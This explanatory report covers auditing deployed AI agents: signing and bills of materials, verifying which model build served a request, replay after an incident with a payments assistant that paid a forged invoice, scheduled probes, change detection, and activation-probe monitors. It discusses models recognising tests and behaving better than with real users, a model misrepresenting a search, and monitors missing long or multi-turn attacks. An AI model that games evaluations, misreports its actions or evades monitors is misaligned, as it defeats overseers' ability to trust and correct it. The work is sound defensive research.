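### Signed models and bills of materials

Anyone who can replace a weight file can usually replace the hash stored next to it. In model signing, the publisher therefore hashes each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files have not changed since signing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that a provider under investigation sign its datasets as well as its weights. A valid signature ties the files to the holder of the key, but it doesn't show that the model is safe or that a particular server had loaded those files when it answered a request.

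An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software libraries in a system, with their versions and suppliers. The idea comes from ordinary software, where companies use such lists to find every product that contains a faulty library. If a dataset is found to contain poisoned examples, the inventory can show which models used it. But an inventory written for a release normally omits things that change daily, such as the contents of a retrieval store. A build manifest can refer to the inventory and add those details.

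### Why a version name does not identify the build

A firm that reaches a model through a provider's interface has no weight files to hash. It sends a model name with each request and gets a name back, but the provider can change a lot without changing that name. Providers of coding agents, for example, may legitimately change the sampling settings, the reasoning mode or the system prompt. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B in nine such configurations and measured how far each moved the agent's behaviour from the default. Three of these permitted configurations moved it further than three altered versions of the weights did.

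The same open model can also behave differently depending on which company serves it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of Kimi K2 in which some companies' versions reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference version on coarse measures of tool calling.

A request is sometimes answered by a different model from the one requested. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents an optional feature that passes a request to another model when a safety classifier declines it, so a request for Claude Fable 5 may return an answer from Claude Opus 4.8. The response gives the name of the model that answered and includes a marker at the handover. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model, and their responses have no marker. An investigator who searched only for markers would attribute those responses to the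 wrong model. The firm should log the model field of every response and the list of attempts that Anthropic includes in the usage data.

The harness may record a model switch in yet another place. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Code program logged such switches as separate events, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. All these fields are useful evidence, but they come from the provider, and a customer cannot verify them independently.

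### What attestation would add

An attestation would let the customer check, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the field still lacks this capability. They want it to cover the retrieval state and serving context as well as the model.

Trusted hardware is one way to check which software a server was running. The processor hashes the software as it loads, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A customer can compare the signed hash with the one they expect. To link a particular answer to that software, the protected software would also have to sign the answer together with the request and the time. Even then, the signatures would not cover a harness or a retrieval store on another machine. Lu and colleagues did not test trusted hardware. They count it among the methods that need the provider's cooperation, which customers of coding agents usually don't have.

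Cryptographic proofs of the computation would remove the need to trust a chip, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, plus about 23 days of preparatory computation.

Token-DiFR is a statistical check on logged outputs. Many servers pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from the seed, so a verifier with the same weights, settings and seed can calculate nearly the same totals. The verifier feeds the whole logged answer through the model in one pass and compares each token with the one it would have picked. A match scores zero, and a mismatch scores the difference between the two tokens' totals, which is usually small if rounding caused it.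 The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the range seen on servers known to be correct.

In tests on three open models, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when the provider followed the specification. With 300 tokens of output, Token-DiFR separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Detecting compression of the key-value cache alone typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from servers that followed the specification on different hardware, the method could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also left one software implementation of that model out of their main analysis because, although it followed the specification, its rounding differences were as large as those from compressing the cache. The investigator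 therefore has to decide in advance which differences to allow between servers that count as running the same build.

The method suits a firm that runs an open model and has logged its seeds. It can't check a closed model unless the provider runs the check. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested it on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a smaller model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. It also provides only weak evidence about a single short output. The request for the Harlow payment might be 50 tokens long, so the firm would have to check it together with other calls from the same day and infer that they all came from one build.

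A companion method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The provider has to store a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations as it generates the answer. But a dishonest provider could write the text by hand, run it through the correct model and store a valid fingerprint.

Customers without weights or seeds can send test questions to the service and compare the answers with known ones. These tests are prone to rejecting honest providers. Lu and colleagues tried six published methods, and each rejected an honest provider in at least one permitted configuration. Using their own evidence, they wrongly rejected 68.6 per cent of honest audits of Qwen3.5-27B when they compared it only with the default configuration, and 1.4 per cent when they compared it with all nine configurations. The tests can help detect unannounced changes, but they examine the current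 service. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that if a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model, no single response will reveal it.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Even with the right build and the exact context c2, the text the assistant had read when it requested the payment, the firm may get a different answer when it runs the model again. The most obvious reason is random sampling, since a new seed gives a new series of draws whenever the temperature is above zero.

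Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in sampling, but rounding errors remain. Computers store most numbers in these models with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to the far larger number. Subtracting the large numbers first gives 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and adding them in a different order can slightly change a token's score.

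The order of addition changes because servers process several requests together in a batch. A kernel may add a list in one go when the batch is large, but divide it among several processor cores when the batch is small, to keep them all busy. The number of other people using the service at that moment therefore affects the rounding in a user's request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identified this as the main reason that model services give varying answers at temperature zero. The kernels that generate text rarely depend on the order in which cores finish, which many engineers had blamed. The same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

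Mixture-of-experts models depend on the batch in another way. They send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Karvonen and colleagues note that when an expert has limited capacity, tokens from other people's requests in the same batch can affect which experts a given token uses.

For an agent, the outside world may also have changed since the original run. A search may return new documents, a tool may return a different balance, and the system prompt may contain the current date. The input is then different, even though the user's request and the build's name may look the same in the logs.

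To measure the effect of batching, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the lab switched to *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

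The experiment used one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 is not a general rate. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, saw the same pattern when they ran 350 varied requests to a smaller model one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for a request often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually diverged at once, because each new token depends on those before it. A rounding difference that changes one word of an agent's reasoning can therefore lead to a different tool call.

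### Servers that repeat their answers

The developers of SGLang and vLLM, the two main open-source serving engines, soon added deterministic modes based on batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's mode in the same month as the original experiment. These modes slow the server down, so later researchers looked for faster methods. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a standard shape so that ordinary kernels add numbers in the same order each time. In Gond and colleagues' method, the server generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them in fixed-size groups, and discards everything after the first mismatch. This method can be limited to selected requests, so a firm could use it only for agents that spend money.

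Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but stop the engine from choosing among them based on the batch. They tested several systems on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. With ordinary SGLang and the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing the load altered the text of 790 answers and the final result of 33. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the text never changed. With random sampling, however, that mode's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method. With Detent, all 512 seeded outputs from each of three models replayed bit for bit in different batches.

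Their guarantee holds only for one deployment, one model and one set of fixed kernel values, and the manifest should record all three. The guarantee must also already be in effect when the incident happens. If the Harlow payment came from an ordinary server, rerunning c2 on a deterministic server can give the same answer every time, but that answer may differ from the one the assistant gave in March.

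### Three kinds of replay

In *playback*, the harness runs again with stored tool results in place of live tools. When the assistant calls `read_file`, it receives the saved text of the Harlow invoice, and when it calls `send_money`, it receives the saved confirmation and no money moves. The firm can also supply the stored model outputs, which tests whether the harness rebuilds c2 exactly. A mismatch suggests a missing record or a change in the code. If the model runs afresh instead, playback shows whether this build can make the same decisions from the same information. Playback stops being a faithful reconstruction once the model requests something new, such as a search of old Harlow invoices, because the firm has no stored result to return.

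*Live re-execution* lets the agent call its tools again. It can show whether the weakness still exists, for example after the firm has tightened its payment rule. It is poor evidence of what happened in March, because the email may be gone and the bank may have blocked the account. It can also repeat the harm, so investigators should connect the agent to test copies of any tool that makes payments, deletes data or sends messages.

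*Repeated sampling from a saved point* means running the model many times from the same stored context, with a new seed each time, to generate its next output. Starting at c2, the firm can estimate how often the assistant requests the payment once it has read the forged invoice, but not how often it would have reached c2. To estimate that, an investigator has to start earlier, where playback is more likely to run into missing tool results. An investigator can also test whether one part of the context causes a behavior by comparing two series of samples that differ only in that part.

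### When a behaviour recurs in 7 of 100 replays

Suppose the firm samples 100 times from c2 and the assistant requests a payment to the account ending 4471 in seven of them. In the other 93, it asks Ortiz to confirm the new account number. The best estimate of the rate is 7 per cent, but another 100 replays might give four or eleven. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

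With p = 0.07, n = 100 and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the range is 3.4 to 13.7 per cent. The simpler textbook formula gives 2 to 12 per cent here. But when there are no recurrences, it gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that a few replays can prove the behaviour impossible.

The calculation assumes that the replays are independent. A hundred runs with the same seed on a deterministic server all produce the same answer, so they count as one replay. The interval also covers only sampling error, so it can be narrow even if the firm has restored the wrong system prompt and is testing a different build.

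If the true rate were 7 per cent, five replays would all miss the behaviour about 70 per cent of the time (0.93⁵), and ten would all miss it 48 per cent of the time. The firm would need 42 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and nearly 90 if the true rate were at the bottom of the interval. Ten replays without a recurrence are compatible with any rate up to about 28 per cent. A supplier who reruns a disputed request a few times and reports that it "could not reproduce the problem" has therefore given very little evidence that the problem is absent.

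Replays estimate how often a build repeats an action recorded in the trace. Even if the action occurs only once in a thousand runs, it still happened if the log is sound, and the bank's reference for the €1,840 transfer supports the log regardless of later replays. If several hundred replays don't reproduce the action, the firm should check that the replayed build matches the manifest and that c2 is complete before it doubts the log.

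## Testing a deployed system on a schedule

Scheduled tests run while nothing seems wrong, unlike replays, which start from a known incident. They give a later investigator dated results to compare. If the payments assistant refused a forged invoice every night until 12 March and then began to pay it, the investigator can check the build manifest for changes on that date. These tests use *behavioural probes*, which are inputs sent to a deployed system to see how it responds. Activation probes are a separate technique for reading a model's internal state.

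### What to send

A fixed prompt is the simplest probe. The firm could send c2, the stored context with the forged invoice, straight to the model every night and count the answers that request a payment to the account ending 4471. Since the input stays the same, any lasting change in that count comes from the model, its settings or the software that serves it. But this test bypasses the harness, so it can't expose a fault in how the harness assembles the context.

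The firm can test the whole build by running complete tasks with known outcomes. It connects the payment tool to a copy of the bank that moves no money, puts an invoice with an altered account number in a test mailbox, and asks the assistant to pay it. Software then checks the copy's records for a payment, because the assistant's closing message may report one that never happened. Each run needs a fresh mailbox and a fresh copy of the bank, or emails and records left over from one run will affect the next.

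Past traffic can test a system on what users actually ask for, including situations that the writers of fixed prompts and invented tasks didn't think of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI reuses this traffic. OpenAI picks recent conversations at random, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has a new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

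Williams and colleagues designed the method to forecast how a model will behave after release. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories. The worst forecast was for GPT-5.4, which sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. A firm can run the same procedure every night on the build it already uses.

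### Setting a baseline and an alarm

Some runs fail even when nothing has changed, so the firm first needs a baseline, the failure rate of a build it has accepted. The baseline should cover at least a week, because server load affects outputs and varies with the hour. A short baseline is risky because, for the median category in the OpenAI data, the rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of that. The firm should also keep the same version of any model that grades the answers, since a new grader can change the failure rate by itself.

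The number of runs the firm needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. For a rise from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂, the usual approximation for each period is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *z*₁ sets the rate of false alarms and *z*₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5 per cent test, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent then requires about 2,300 runs before the change and another 2,300 after it.

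| Failure rate before and after | Runs needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

A long baseline reduces the number of new runs needed. If the firm has run enough tests to be nearly certain that the old rate is 1 per cent, it needs only about 980 new runs to detect a doubling.

Many probes never produce a failure, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, as it is for replays that never reproduce an action. After 300 forged invoices without a payment, the firm can rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent.

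A nightly test at the 5 per cent significance level will raise about 18 false alarms a year, and a firm that tracks 20 such measures will get about one a day. Staff soon ignore alarms that frequent, so the threshold has to be stricter. If the firm runs 300 tests a night and the baseline failure rate is 1 per cent, it expects three failures. An alarm set at ten or more failures will go off by chance about once in 1,000 nights. It has a 93 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate to 5 per cent on the first night, but only an 8 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 2 per cent. To detect the smaller rise, the firm has to pool results over a week or more, or keep a running total of excess failures and raise the alarm when the total grows too large.

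These figures, like the replay estimates, are valid only if the runs are independent. The prompts must also be representative of the system's actual work. Running ten prompts 30 times each gives a good estimate for those ten prompts but a much weaker one for invoices in general.

### Comparing whole answers

A pass rate reflects little of what a model writes, so the model could change considerably and still pass the same tests. The firm would then learn of the change only when it caused a failure that no test covered. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes comparing the answers themselves. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a reference and from the service under test, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be a copy of the published weights or the same service at an earlier date, which also works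 for closed models.

Their measure of the difference between the reference distribution *P* and the current distribution *Q* is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

E stands for an average, *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the reference, and *q* and *q*′ are two answers from the current service. The function *k* scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are, and is zero for answers to different prompts. In the version that worked best, *k* counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "Harlow sent an invoice" and "Harlow sent two invoices" score two. When the service has not changed, answers from the two sets resemble each other as much as answers within one set do, so the three terms cancel out, and a positive result suggests a change.

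Even if the two distributions are the same, chance will make the estimated discrepancy differ from zero. To find out by how much, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the discrepancy, repeating this process perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the recalculated discrepancies are at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

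Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had compressed or watermarked, using 25 prompts, answers of up to 50 tokens and an average of ten answers per prompt. The median power was 77.4 per cent. They then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 served something different from the weights Meta had released. A positive result does not show why a service differs or whether it got worse.

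A later test by Zhu and colleagues (2025), described by Karvonen and colleagues, needs only one answer per prompt from the service. It ranks that answer against about 100 answers from a reference model. If the service is running the same model, every rank is equally likely. The tester must run the reference model locally, which again excludes closed models.

### Detecting a change from a few tokens

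Gao and colleagues' test takes 250 answers each time, which is a lot for an hourly check. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced this to ten requests with one token of output each. Their prompt is the single letter "x". Some services return, along with each token, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These numbers fluctuate because of rounding, so the method averages them for each candidate token over the ten requests. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages:

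*S* = (1/*m*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *m* is the number of candidate tokens, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the old and new averages for token *i*. Shuffling the samples shows how large *S* gets by chance.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models, some changed by a single step of further training. They measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

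The method works only where a provider returns log probabilities, and 23 per cent of the services reachable through the marketplace OpenRouter did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need them. It searches for *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more first tokens of the answer are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, rounding noise makes the answer vary between the tied tokens, and a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. The tester records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then checks the service later with three new requests per input. An unchanged model with two tied tokens gives the same token three times in a quarter of checks, so one input would not be enough. All five inputs would do so by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

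| Method | What the service must return | Requests per check | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 250 answers of 50 tokens | 0.670 |
| Algebra questions from a standard benchmark | Text | 1,000 answers of 5 tokens | 0.878 |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | 10 answers of 1 token | 0.915 |
| Border inputs | Text | 15 answers of 1 token | 0.9 |

The first three scores come from the same 290 copies, and the last comes from a similar set based on nine models. Model equality testing scored low because many of the changes were so small.

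Both groups then monitored commercial services. The log-probability study checked 189 of them every hour for more than four months. With 1.7 million responses to check, a 5 per cent test would have raised tens of thousands of false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compared each day's samples with the previous day's, and reported a change only when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. Most remain unconfirmed, because two providers replied that they could not share details and two did not reply.

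In their border-input study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. They found border inputs for only about three-quarters of the 131 services they searched.

These checks compare a service with its own past rather than with a specification, so they avoid some of the false accusations that Lu and colleagues found in tests of honest providers. They can't distinguish a change of model from a change of graphics processor or an edit to the system prompt. They are best used as a quick trigger for the slower tests of behaviour.

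### Faults that existing tests missed

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in Anthropic's serving systems that made Claude's answers intermittently worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic already had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial deployments in place when the faults occurred.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so users who reached the wrong server tended to stay on it, while others noticed nothing.

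Engineers introduced the second fault on 25 August when they misconfigured one type of server. Models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code. The third appeared when new code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug. The software sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

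Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay in finding the faults. Its evaluations were noisy, and they didn't capture the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems.

Another possible reason follows from the sample-size formula. Suppose, using invented failure rates, that a task fails 10 per cent of the time normally and 30 per cent of the time on the wrong server. When 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate rises to only 10.16 per cent, and detecting that rise takes more than 500,000 runs in each period. When 16 per cent do, about 1,600 runs per period are enough. A tester who can send requests to each group of servers separately needs only about 60 runs per group. Any fault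 that affects a small share of traffic is similarly hard to detect from the overall failure rate.

Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the other two changes and replaced the approximate token-selection method with an exact one. It added checks for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and develop better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

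In April 2026 the company explained another decline, this time in its coding agent, Claude Code, and two related products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the model interface was unaffected. On 4 March, engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. On 26 March, they released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, they added a line to the system prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

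The idle-session bug passed code review, automated tests and internal use. It appeared only in old sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The new prompt line had also passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found its effect only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes that prompt, and has more of its staff use the public version of the product.

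In both cases, users noticed the problem before the tests detected it. A firm should therefore record complaints with dates and trace identifiers, and run more tests when complaints cluster, even if the scheduled tests are passing.

### A new model, a new harness or new users

The Claude Code case shows why a firm should test the model both directly and through the harness. Comparing those results with the failure rate in live use narrows down the cause of a change.

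| Fixed prompts sent to the model | Complete tasks through the harness | Failures in live use | First place to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Changed | The model or the software that serves it |
| Stable | Changed | Changed | The harness, system prompt, tools or retrieval store |
| Stable | Stable | Changed | The mix of requests, or a fault the tests don't reach |

The direct prompts have to use the same model settings as the harness. Otherwise, a change like the lower reasoning default would make live answers worse while the results of the direct prompts stayed stable. That difference helps locate the change, but it could mislead someone who thought the settings were identical.

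If the firm suspects a harness change, it can check by running the old harness with the current model. If that restores the old failure rate, the engineers can undo the harness changes one at a time, as Anthropic did with the prompt. Testing the old model with the current harness is harder, because the provider may have withdrawn the old model.

A different mix of users can raise the failure rate even if the build hasn't changed. Suppose the assistant fails on 1 per cent of domestic invoices and 5 per cent of foreign ones. If foreign invoices grow from 10 to 35 per cent of the work, the overall rate rises from 1.4 to 2.4 per cent, although the assistant handles each kind as well as before. The firm should compare rates within each type of request, or reweight the new results to match the old mix.

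Williams and colleagues measured how much the test environment and the mix of requests each contributed to errors in their own forecasts. To isolate the effect of the environment, they had GPT-5.4 answer requests from its own period in the test environment and compared the results with its behaviour in real use. They then had it answer requests from the period of an older model, GPT-5.2, in the same test environment, to isolate the effect of the mix of requests. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 in practice. A firm whose replayed traffic gives different results from live use should therefore check the test setup before attributing the difference to changes in user requests.

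### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise a probe and behave better than it does with real users. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some tests of model behaviour. This is a serious objection to relying on nightly tests, because an assistant with a low failure rate in the tests could fail more often with real users.

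Recent models are good at distinguishing tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest scored highest. The benchmark measures this ability, but not how often a model considers whether it is being tested during ordinary work, or acts on the suspicion that it is.

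Another measure is how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares that rate in Beam's safety tests with the rate on prompts from real use and finds them similar, except in tests that try to talk the model out of its rules. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so not mentioning one is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised it.

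Attempts to make invented tests more realistic have helped only a little. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models a simulated safety test beside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the models would pick the test half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 picked it in 2 per cent of pairs, and in 7 per cent after the researchers had the simulator redraft each step using the tested model's criticism. The same change raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 10 to 26 per cent.

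In the more realistic tests, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, while GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute much of the change to the subtler scenarios, so it does not isolate the effect of awareness.

The best reply to the objection that a model may recognise a test is to build probes from real traffic. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Obvious clues in the conventional tests included exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py`. Rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones, both on this classification and on two measures of the model's reasoning about being tested.

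Agents are harder to test this way because a replay also needs believable tool results. For coding agents, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools. When that model had little context, a judging model mistook its simulations for real runs in 11.6 per cent of comparisons. When it had the original transcript, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if the judge were guessing. A small firm may not have all of these resources.

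Li and colleagues found one remaining clue, which is that models judged conversations differently depending on which model had written the earlier replies. Regenerating up to nine of the latest messages did not remove the effect. A firm can reduce the problem by drawing its samples from recent conversations with the model being tested. It should also mark test runs in the trace so that investigators can find them, without putting the mark in the context the model reads.

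Real traffic cannot supply every test a firm needs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between a model's suspicion that it is being tested when the environment is unrealistic and when the task itself is the cause. A request to do something that nobody yet trusts AI systems with is good evidence of a test, however convincing the details. Replayed traffic is also unlikely to contain rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million, so firms still need invented tests for the worst cases.

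If an assistant always behaves well in tests it recognises, its failure rate there is a poor estimate of its conduct elsewhere, but the tests can still detect changes, because a sudden shift in its answers points to a change in the build. The bigger risk to change detection is that the provider recognises the monitoring requests and keeps its answers to them constant. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be hard to hide, because the provider's other answers would no longer match. A firm can make such deception even harder by varying its prompts and sending them through the same account as its ordinary work.

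## Monitors that read activations, reasoning and actions

A nightly test can show that the payments assistant has started to pay forged invoices, but the firm needs a *monitor* to catch one when it arrives during the day. A monitor is an automated process that examines live activity and raises alerts. Some monitors read the model's activations, while others are language models that read what an agent wrote and did. Their scores and alerts also give investigators a dated record of what looked suspicious.

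### From labelled examples to a live score

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. For each token, every layer of the model produces a *hidden state* *h*, a list of several thousand numbers. The probe uses these numbers to detect whether the text has some property, such as being a request for help with a cyberattack. It adds little computation because the model has already computed *h* to answer.

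McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which an answer could lead to serious harm. They had GPT-4o write and grade examples of high-stakes and low-stakes requests, then removed those with doubtful labels and those that a simple word-counting program could sort by telltale words such as "trivial". They ran the rest through Llama-3.3-70B and collected the hidden states from layer 31 of 80.

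Training a simple probe means finding a list of weights *w*, one for each number in *h*, and a constant *b*. The score for one token is then:

*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The term *w*·*h* is the sum of each number in *h* multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid turns this sum plus the constant *b* into a score between 0 and 1. If *h* had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and *b* were −0.4, the total would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7 and the score would be 0.67. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until high-stakes examples score close to 1 and low-stakes examples close to 0.

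A conversation has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining them into one score.

| Rule | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all tokens | A short harmful passage has little effect on a long text |
| Last token | Uses only the final token | Ignores most of the evidence |
| Maximum | Uses the highest-scoring token | One misleading word can raise an alert |
| Maximum of rolling means | Averages each short run of tokens and takes the highest average | Can miss a meaning that is spread over the whole conversation |
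| Attention | Averages all tokens, with weights the probe has learned | Can still dilute a short passage in a very long text |

An attention probe learns two lists of numbers, *q* and *v*. For each token *j*, *q* determines how much the token counts, and *v* determines how far it pushes the score up or down:

score = Σ exp(*q*·*h*ⱼ)(*v*·*h*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*q*·*h*ⱼ)

This rule did best in development, slightly better than using the mean, while using the last token did consistently badly. The operator then chooses a threshold, and the monitor raises an alert when the score exceeds it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones.

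McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six datasets that differed from the training examples, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The average AUC was above 0.91, so a high-stakes conversation usually scored higher than a low-stakes one. Deployment is a more demanding test. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected only 43 per cent of high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor detected 55 per cent. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation that the language-model monitors used. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the probes noticeably.

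### Long contexts and unfamiliar inputs

Averaging works poorly when only a small fraction of a text is harmful. Suppose 20 harmful tokens each have a total of +5 before the sigmoid, and every other token has −1. In a 100-token request, the mean is +0.2 and the score is 0.55. In a 100,000-token request with the same 20 harmful tokens, the mean is almost exactly −1 and the score falls to 0.27.

Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but each extra token gives harmless text another chance to trigger an alert. If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a misleadingly high score, a harmless request would trigger a false alert 0.1 per cent of the time at 100 tokens and 63 per cent of the time at 100,000 tokens.

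In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report both problems at Google DeepMind. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used short examples because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The long test prompts were mostly code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives some of their results, along with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a monitor.

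| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | False alerts on short ordinary requests | False alerts on long ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Maximum, 20 separate scorers | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
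| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

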